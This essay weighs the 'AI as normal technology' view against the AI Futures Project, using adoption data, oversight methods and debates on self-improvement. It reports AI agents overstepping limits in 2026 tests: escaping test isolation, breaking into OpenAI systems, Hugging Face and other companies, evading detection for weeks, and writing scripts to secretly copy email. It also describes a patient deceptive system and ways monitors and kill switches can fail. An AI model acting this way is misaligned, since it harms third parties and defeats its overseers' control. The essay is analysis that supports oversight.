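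Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025 that generative AI might be spreading much more slowly than personal computers did, after adjusting for hours of use and the high price of a computer. The AI Futures Project thought generative AI appeared to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. According to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, American workers and firms are adopting it about as fast as they adopted personal computers in the 1980s, which supports neither claim.

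TechInformed reports on a Federal Reserve staff note that compares three surveys of AI adoption, which give a lower figure for firms than for workers. About 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025 and about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, while an estimated 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right because a large firm counts as only one firm but employs many workers. If a town has nine shops with 5 employees each and one factory with 155, and only the factory adopts AI, then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI but about 78 percent of its workers have an employer that does. If 82 of the factory's employees use it themselves, that is 41 percent of the town's workers.

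The wording of survey questions also matters. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes a puzzle in the firm data more to survey design than to economics. The Census figure barely moved over the winter and spring of 2026. But *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* (Human Progress) reports that in the New York Fed's region, the share of service firms using AI rose from 40 to over 60 percent in a year, and the share of manufacturers rose from 26 percent to about half.

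Most of this use is shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80 percent of occupations, and on more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But at least half of workers use it in only 40 percent of occupations and on less than 3 percent of tasks. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and also found adoption "widespread but shallow." The executives believed productivity gains were larger than the researchers could measure.

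The reasons firms give for holding back on AI fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey, more than a third of firms that did not use AI worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and about a third lacked staff with the right skills. They mentioned cost least often. Tran (2026) reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the greatest need in the Minneapolis Fed's region may be for basic training at businesses still experimenting with AI.

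However, some barriers to diffusion can disappear very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between thinking and answering directly by default, so users didn't need years to change their habits.

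Overall, the surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that economic change will be gradual. They are much less useful for judging danger, because none of them measures how much authority people give to AI. A thousand employees who ask a chatbot to improve their emails all count as users, though they give it almost no power. The Census Bureau would count a bank as just one more business using AI even if the bank gave a system a great deal of power by letting it send payments without limit.

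### AI-written code inside AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes much faster adoption at Anthropic itself. In May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase. About 15 months earlier, before Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much as they could have without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The company also has an interest in these numbers, because it was reportedly preparing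 to go public when it published them (Fortune, 2026).

Even heavily discounted, the figures show very fast adoption in a company with few of the usual barriers. Software tests quickly show whether most code works, and a bug caught by a test does little harm. Much of what a programmer needs to know is written down in the code. The product's developers sit beside its users, so they can improve it within days, and no regulator has to approve each new use. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of slow diffusion therefore also explains why diffusion was fast here. The barriers they describe may slow adoption in hospitals without slowing the companies that build the most capable systems.

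Writing code is a capability, and Anthropic's engineers still decide what to build and supervise the work. But the company's examples also show it giving Claude access to its systems. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested settings one by one on the live system, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A system that can do this has some power, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, over the machines Anthropic uses to train its models.

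An automated reviewer based on Claude also now reads each proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. But if Claude writes most of the code, a review by another copy of Claude is a less independent check, and the safeguard depends on how carefully people read the code as well. Anthropic expects that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the amount Claude writes, and a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to do less of it.

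In their 2025 exchange, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that they were rapidly deferring to AI in many areas, with systems leading teams, handling purchasing and moving significant amounts of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's account partly matches her scenario. Claude does a large share of the engineering, with growing independence, but people still choose the goals, and Anthropic does not report that Claude makes purchases or controls money.

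Anthropic says that the wider economy is still at an early stage of adopting today's models. Cotra feared roughly this situation, in which adoption is much faster inside AI companies than outside. It is also compatible with Narayanan's prediction that the effects elsewhere will be gradual, because a model that writes nearly all of one company's software still can't run a hospital or a power grid.

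### Which routes to power depend on wide adoption

Slow diffusion delays AI from gaining power only as far as AI depends on many organizations to give it that power. It would help a lot against gradual disempowerment, because people have much longer to notice and respond if firms and governments take 60 years instead of 10 to replace them with AI. It would help less in *AI 2027*, where one company and one government make most of the important decisions, and it would hardly affect an AI that escapes and takes what it needs.

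Narayanan and Kapoor claim that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than develop it. They draw the broader conclusion that the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's effects. The distinction between developing and deploying is clear for a hospital, which buys a product that somebody else has finished, but not for an AI company. When Anthropic gives Claude access to a training cluster, it is deploying one system to develop the next, and it can do so before anyone outside the company has used either.

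"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that a system can't become very capable in the real world without learning from wide use, so an AI company that kept its systems to itself would end up with systems that were brilliant at programming and inept at nearly everything else. If this is right, slow diffusion would also limit capability, Cotra's sudden change could not happen, and much of the paper's conclusion would still hold.

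The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It thinks self-driving cars took two decades because AI learns much less from each example than people do. It expects this to improve, and sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level. The comparison is a good argument against treating two decades as a fixed limit. It is less convincing about tacit knowledge, because even a very fast learner has to spend time in an office to find out, for example, which surgeon runs late. But learning that takes an employee a few weeks would not delay a fast-learning AI for decades, and a developer could copy what the AI learned to every other office with the same problem.

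Cotra suggested AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, and then need only a little practice in the real world. Narayanan agreed this would count heavily against his view. He thought the best evidence would be a real-world skill that a company had developed almost entirely in the lab, such as driving or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client.

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team set out what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They said that rapid gains in AI capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if the gains happened in secret, because secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination. This concern is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks come mainly from deployment. It means that outsiders need to know what is happening inside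 AI companies before any product reaches the public, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

### Data that could separate the two views

Surveys of ordinary AI use probably won't settle the disagreement in the next few years. In their joint statement, both groups expect diffusion to be fairly gradual until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore what both groups predicted. Some of the statement's authors had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

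Tests of simple everyday tasks have a similar problem, because success would count against the normal-technology view but failure would fit either view. Narayanan told Cotra that his thinking would change considerably if a general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights arrived within a year or two. But both groups later agreed that they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

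Data on how much authority AI systems have would be more useful. Researchers could count the systems that can spend money, change important software or operate machinery without a person's approval, and estimate the most damage each could do before someone stopped it. The organizations that give AI the most authority matter more than the average one. If even they kept tight limits as their systems improved, Narayanan and Kapoor would have much better evidence for their view than they have now. If a few gave away authority quickly while average use stayed limited, the AI Futures Project would be right that the most permissive organizations set the pace.

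The most informative figures from AI companies would be how long they use a system internally before releasing it, what access they give it during that time, and what share of its code they merge without anyone reading it. They could also publish controlled trials of how much their systems speed up different kinds of staff. Cotra proposed measurements of this kind, and Narayanan strongly supported them. He regarded disclosure as a much lighter burden on companies than restrictions on open models.

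Governments could publish similar records of decisions in which officials rely on AI. Militaries will probably disclose the least, so outsiders may find it hardest to check the claim about slow diffusion where a mistake could be most dangerous.

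## Whether institutions can keep power from capable AI

If the most permissive organizations set the pace, a lot depends on whether they can give an AI system authority and still restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, mostly with methods that engineers already know. They expect market pressure to make most firms use these methods, and regulators to deal with the rest. In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers, which gives some evidence about how well this approach works.

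### Access in stages

The first safeguard in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is staged adoption, in which a system is given important tasks only after doing well at minor ones. A bank might start by having an AI system sort customers' emails. If that goes well for some months, the bank lets it draft payment orders, then send small ones, then larger ones. At each step the staff learn how the system fails, and they can withdraw a permission without much disruption.

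This works well against systems that fail at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of systems are sound, 5 percent are careless and 5 percent are patient. A careless system misbehaves on one task in a hundred, whatever the task. A patient one wants the bank's money and behaves perfectly until it can send a large payment. The bank gives its system 500 small tasks and sees no misbehavior. The chance that a careless system would get through is:

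0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The probability that the bank has a careless system therefore falls from 5 percent to about 0.03 percent. But the probability that it has a patient one rises from 5 to 5.3 percent, because every patient system passes. Another 5,000 small tasks would not lower the probability of a patient system.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the problem of deceptive systems by arguing that detection is improving too, and that argument applies here. In the example, an inspection that caught half of the patient systems would lower the 5.3 percent to 2.7 percent. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the bank relies on inspection and limits, rather than on the 500 small tasks, to protect it from the worst case. Perhaps only the developer can carry out the inspection, and the limits would have to hold even if the inspection missed something.

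### Methods of oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor list many methods from several fields that fall between leaving safety decisions to a well-trained model and having a person approve everything it does. The table applies some of them to the bank.

| Method | Field | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Many industries | Test the system before it starts work and every few months afterwards |
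| Monitoring | Many industries | Watch payments as they happen and call a person when something looks odd |
| Least privilege | Cybersecurity | Give the system access to one account instead of all of them |
| Fail-safes | System safety engineering | Make payments stop by default if the system malfunctions |
| Circuit breakers | System safety engineering | Halt everything once the day's payments pass a set total |
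| Reversible actions | Human-computer interaction | Hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it |
| Formal verification | Computer science | Prove mathematically that the payment software obeys its limits |
| Layered oversight | AI safety research | Have a simple, reliable program check the orders of a more capable one |

Most of these methods work even if no one knows the system's goals. A daily payment limit blocks a large transfer whether it is attempted by a thief or by an AI system that waited for the chance to make it. The methods are therefore a stronger part of the case than staged testing.

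The methods also have drawbacks. Customers who want immediate payments may leave a bank that holds payments for a day. And a limit protects the bank only if the AI system can't change it. The daily limit is stored on a computer, and a system that was good enough at hacking could raise it.

### The comparison with an intelligence service

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is important, and in *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it thinks control is suited to an early period, when AI is close to human ability, and mainly provides time to develop something better.

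To explain why, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not Mossad. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough against an adversary that is not Mossad, but nothing you do will save you from Mossad.

According to the AI Futures Project, ordinary cybersecurity assumes that defenders know who is on their side, that attackers will not spend as much on one target as a state could, and that hackers may evade the law for a while but will not overturn it. Defenders don't have to consider, for example, whether their spam filter is working against them. A hostile superintelligence would violate all three assumptions. Organizations that face foreign spies can't make the first one either, so they put a lot of effort into checking that their own people are loyal,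 and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that defenses against criminals will also protect against misaligned AI. This claim has a weakness, because a bank, for example, aims most of its defenses at outsiders, and an AI system that works for the bank starts as an insider.

But intelligence agencies don't rely on loyalty alone. They let each officer read only what the job requires, and when they investigate leaks, they assume one of their own people may be responsible. These are forms of least privilege and monitoring. If alignment is as difficult as the AI Futures Project believes, developers will need the same measures as long as they can't check an AI's loyalty. So the comparison is a good argument against relying on control alone, but it doesn't show that control fails against AI systems well short of superintelligence.

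### Self-driving cars and social media

Oversight helps only if organizations use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competing companies have often cut corners on safety, citing steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. The companies saved money while workers and customers bore risks they couldn't judge. Regulation ended these races to cut corners by making companies pay for poor safety, through inspections, liability and labeling.

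Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, where they think Waymo's caution helped it do better than Cruise and Uber. Several regulators shared oversight of the industry. They set fairly light rules and gathered evidence, but every company knew it could lose its license. Tesla fits the pattern less well. Critics have often accused it of using its customers as testers, and it faces lawsuits and investigations, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was still unclear how much this would hurt the company. With only four companies in the sample, Tesla's outcome could change the pattern a good deal.

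Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social harms. Competition made matters worse, because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason is that researchers still disagree about what harm the feeds cause, whereas everyone can see which company's car crashed. Another is that people have had a century to develop standards for transportation. In the early decades of the automobile, nobody considered safety the manufacturer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

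Knowing who is responsible may not be enough, though. In July 2025 the social media platform X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Everyone knew X was responsible. The AI Futures Project points out that X took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that markets can't discipline a company whose mistake "might take down civilization with it", because the company would go out of business only after the harm was done. They propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful. This exception may matter more than the general rule that markets discipline companies, because only a few companies build the most capable systems, and a catastrophe would need only one of them to fail.

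### Ordinary and extraordinary government

Derek Thompson argued in May 2026 that AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling some products. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it acts on expected harms rather than ones that have happened, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three, while a law that paid hospitals to fix known security flaws would have none.

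They give two examples of overreaction from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information online. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

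Narayanan and Kapoor's closest precedent for today's AI is software that searches other software for flaws. Such tools have been better than any unaided person for years. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of defense. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. These tools also need a person to use them, so the precedent is little evidence about a system that looks for flaws without being asked.

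The part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that most challenges their own view is about government. Resilience needs Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to warn schools and power companies about new threats. They write that the federal government is not known for doing this well. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. In their view, policymakers will either improve how government ordinarily works or end up taking extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

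"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will keep AI under control, which has to assume that governments that are bad at providing resilience will get better at it. Resilience may well be the right policy anyway, so this weakens the paper's prediction more than its advice.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model for internal use only was mainly responsible. Albergotti's *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit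 METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks on Hugging Face.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three cases in 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, according to The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026). In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken unapproved actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to the Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

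People had granted some of this access, left some of it open by mistake, and lost some of it to agents that took it.

| Incident | Granted | Left open by mistake | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A hacking task, with reduced safeguards | Weaknesses in the isolation of the test | Internet access, parts of OpenAI's research systems, parts of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | A hacking task | A connection to the real internet | Access to three companies' systems |
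| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | A hacking task and internet access | Nothing that the institute reported | Unapproved actions in 10 runs |

The Anthropic cases owe the most to human error. The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a mistake involving an evaluation partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access and had been given no boundaries, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. But human error doesn't explain everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that the model continued after its own reasoning had identified a problem.

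The OpenAI case is the clearest example of AI taking access that nobody had offered. Slow adoption could not have prevented it.

None of this was close to catastrophic power. Nothing suggests damage near the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and the agents were trying to find out how the test was graded. The op-ed proposes that people have lost control of an operation when they can't prevent, interrupt or contain an AI's unauthorized actions in the time available. By this standard, the AI Security Institute kept control, because it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. OpenAI lost control of one operation for some time and then regained it.

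The agents' access was more worrying than the damage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Karnofsky's population of copies would need computing power to grow. These agents were only trying to get a better test result, but agents with a larger goal could have used the same access to pursue it.

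The three breaches in 141,006 runs amount to about one in 47,000, or about 21 in a million similar runs. This calculation only illustrates that a small fraction can still mean many breaches, because the true rate depends heavily on the circumstances. In the British test, where agents were deliberately given internet access and some of the developers' protections were switched off, agents took unapproved actions in 8 percent of runs.

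### How well detection worked

The discovery of these breaches is evidence for the normal-technology view, but several took a long time to find. Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents continued the effort undetected for weeks. Anthropic's cases went back to April, and the company found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, according to ZURB's *Your Agent Doesn't Know It Left the Test Room*.

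Hugging Face's alarms went off, but they ranked the intrusion too low for anyone to act. The company later counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Its defense failed for lack of attention, a problem that faster AI systems can easily make worse for the people watching them.

OpenAI had apparently been checking the agents' steps one at a time. An action that looks harmless alone can be alarming as part of a sequence, and Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring whole sequences should be standard. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told the magazine that tests like OpenAI's had been normal for years, but that the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Both may be right, in which case OpenAI kept using precautions that had been adequate for weaker models.

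Albergotti thinks the incident tested the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against AI, and that the idea "came up short". It was not a very fair test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI can disarm defenders. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) similarly argued in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that defenders need the best AI and that the American government should promise not to ban models with strong hacking skills.

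Anthropic's records also contain a little evidence for alignment. ZURB, a design company, reports that the three Claude models behaved differently when they encountered real systems. The oldest kept attacking, another wrongly concluded that it was still in a game, and the newest stopped on its own. If better training caused the difference, alignment worked in a case where the limits around the test had failed. But three models are a small sample, and the newest may only have been better at recognizing that the systems were real.

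Training can also have side effects. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though the agent never ran them. The company suspects the behavior came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

People tend to discover the incidents that agents hide badly. A patient system like the one in the bank example would not have appeared in these records, so proponents who expect a treacherous turn can say that the incidents are compatible with their view. But the incidents also gave people an early warning, which many proponents doubted would come in a useful form.

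### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded

Commentators disagreed about who or what was to blame. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. According to Lawfare, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI took the breach as a sign of what superintelligence could do and called for an international ban on developing it.

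Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between these two in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security experts that known methods would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, but they do not think existing methods will be enough as agents improve. They want more research on control, usable tools based on it, and changes inside companies so that staff use the tools. They still think an extra dollar is better spent on control than on alignment.

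They also admit three mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, before wide release. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

At the same time, they think the incidents support their expectation of continuity, in which problems become visible while they are still small. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. They write that whether companies change their behavior as a result is a test of their framework.

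Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their position on research somewhat. In 2025 they wrote that people could stay in control of AI without "technical breakthroughs". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this claim deeply wrong, though its author thinks their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor still do not say that control needs a breakthrough, but they now say that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in learning how.

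The admission about companies is more damaging. If known methods would have prevented the breach, the incident is fairly good evidence that institutional control can work, but it is also evidence that a leading AI company will not always use it, even with a great deal to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected market forces to produce most of the necessary caution. Gary Marcus, a scientist generally skeptical of AI companies' claims, told PBS in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that OpenAI had seen warning signs and done nothing about them.

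### Pauses, laws and liability

Companies did react once the incidents were public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a hold on its largest planned training run until August 28. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the company had put off the public release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. A company that delays a product for this reason is doing what Narayanan and Kapoor hoped for. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided differently.

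Companies can also drop voluntary promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company may only let a less careful one overtake it. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation has to end this kind of race.

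So far the American government has mostly relied on more promises from companies. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Outside auditors could still be useful if they see what happens during testing, but a company that signed can later ignore them.

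The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The July breaches happened during testing, and the main model in OpenAI's case was not for sale. The rules focus on public release, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025, so they may not cover much of the danger that the two have since acknowledged.

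Schneier doubts that national laws can do much. He thinks regulation would have to be global, which he calls nearly impossible, and he expects the companies' money to weaken any American rules. Narayanan and Kapoor had been less worried about countries neglecting safety, because they expected accidents to do most of their harm locally. They compared AI to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race but did provoke a backlash in countries that feared accidents. The comparison works for a hospital's AI system, but not for agents that can break into computers on other continents as easily as nearby ones.

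Liability may be the most promising approach, and Narayanan and Kapoor want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are responsible for what their agents do. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reports that supporters of the idea include Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. Courts have hardly ruled on the question yet. The OpenAI case looks fairly simple because one company supplied the models, the test and the computers. Anthropic's case also involved a partner, and National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that responsibility is split when a developer, a testing firm and a customer each control part of a system. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock describes an agent that divides its task among thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct who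 decided what.

Even clear liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount they could be made to pay. A company that might owe a billion dollars has a strong reason to be careful, but it has little more reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

Members of Congress have also proposed a "kill switch" bill, covered in Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Harvard AI scientist Joshua Joseph explains that to shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it runs on and the person responsible for it, and have some way to force that hardware off. In July, OpenAI could do all of this once it understood what was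 happening, because the agents depended largely on its own computers. If an agent had copied itself to rented servers in several countries, OpenAI could not have shut it down with its own switch.

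## Self-improvement, time horizons and uncertain risks

People need time to write laws, run audits and prepare shutdown plans, so how well these measures work depends partly on how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades, but the AI Futures Project expects much less time because it thinks recursive self-improvement will begin soon. Thompson calls "AI as Normal Technology" one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI he has seen, then asks what happens if it is wrong and describes an opposing case that starts with self-improvement.

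### The period each side describes

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI but don't try to look beyond it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They see no need to look further because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios. If AI could go from the world they describe to something far more powerful within a year, people would have little time for the preparations the essay postpones.

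Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates for this world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they recall that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, the team asks about 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. The AI Futures Project has had to guess from the pair's analogy that they put the next stage 50 to 100 years away.

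The two groups give more specific forecasts in their joint statement in Asterisk, and these conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, which would match the best humans.

The argument for superintelligence risk has no deadline, so it could be right even if strong AGI took until 2090. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast could be correct for 50 years and still not show whether people would keep control after that.

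### Whether the exception for self-improvement is new

Narayanan and Kapoor have described self-improvement differently at different times.

| Date | Text | What it says about self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The essay | It may be possible, but a gradual increase in automated research is more likely |
| September 2025 | The guide | The thesis holds "even in the face of" self-improvement; a footnote adds that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens |
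| July 2026 | Narayanan's keynote | The framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as through self-improvement |

In the full sentence, Narayanan is talking about a discontinuity that makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, so the keynote looks like a retreat only if one reads those three words alone. He gives self-improvement as an example of how the discontinuity might happen, then argues that it probably would not happen that way.

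He argues that people confuse four kinds of progress: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them implies any of the others. For example, an AI company could achieve self-improvement in its lab while hospitals still had to run clinical trials. He compares the four to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they get closer.

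Narayanan also thinks the term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design, and a program tests them and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", a kind of automatic tuning that researchers have used for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas help improve AI. A company could achieve the first and announce it in words that most people would take to mean the second.

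The argument has therefore hardly changed. In both 2025 and 2026, the authors accepted that self-improvement might prove them wrong and explained why they did not expect it to. But this exception has moved from a footnote to the first of the keynote's three main claims, and self-improvement seems closer. In the guide, the authors wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. Ten months later, Narayanan called it "achievable in the lab" and asked his audience to suppose that it happened within a year. He may have meant the weaker kind, since he expects near-term self-improvement mostly to make AI faster and more efficient, and he was speaking only for himself. Even so, the framework is easier to defend if it is meant to hold only until self-improvement disrupts it.

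### Growth that is continuous and very fast

The AI Futures Project calls AI self-improvement its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 it expected the self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation of AI research would probably increase gradually, without a "singular, discontinuous moment". The AI Futures Project replied that it agreed, because its own model has no discontinuities either. It compared the growth it expects to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

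An invented example shows how this works. Two AI systems both double in capability in their first year. The first keeps doubling once a year. The second improves itself, so that each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all its doublings, in months, is:

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60

In theory, the second system's capability becomes infinite after five years. A real system would hit a limit first, such as a shortage of computing power or useful ideas.

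| Time | Steady doubling | Doubling that speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | About 5 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | About 17 times |
| 4 years | 16 times | About 150 times |
| 4½ years | About 23 times | About 1,300 times |

Neither system ever makes a sudden jump, and after two years an observer with imperfect measurements could hardly tell them apart. By the time the difference is obvious, the second system is improving more in six months than the first does in four years. The normal-technology framework would no longer hold if AI improved faster than people could respond. "Discontinuity" is a poor name for this, because it can happen without a sudden jump.

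Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research will speed up like this, partly because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If the same is true of AI research, systems that wrote a thousand times as many papers might not produce many more new ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but says it could happen in any field.

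They also disagree about limits outside the lab. The AI Futures Project thinks that companies with a superintelligence could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This would work better for some limits than others. An AI might persuade an agency to drop a form, but it could not measure patients' five-year survival in one year. Such delays would not, however, hold up an AI that was stealing money or computing power.

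### What both groups say would follow from strong AGI

Both sides agree in Asterisk that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". When machines take over a task today, people move on to other tasks. Strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as people at learning new tasks, so people might have nothing left to move on to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if this happened, their view would have failed or stopped being useful, which is a clearer test than any in their original essay.

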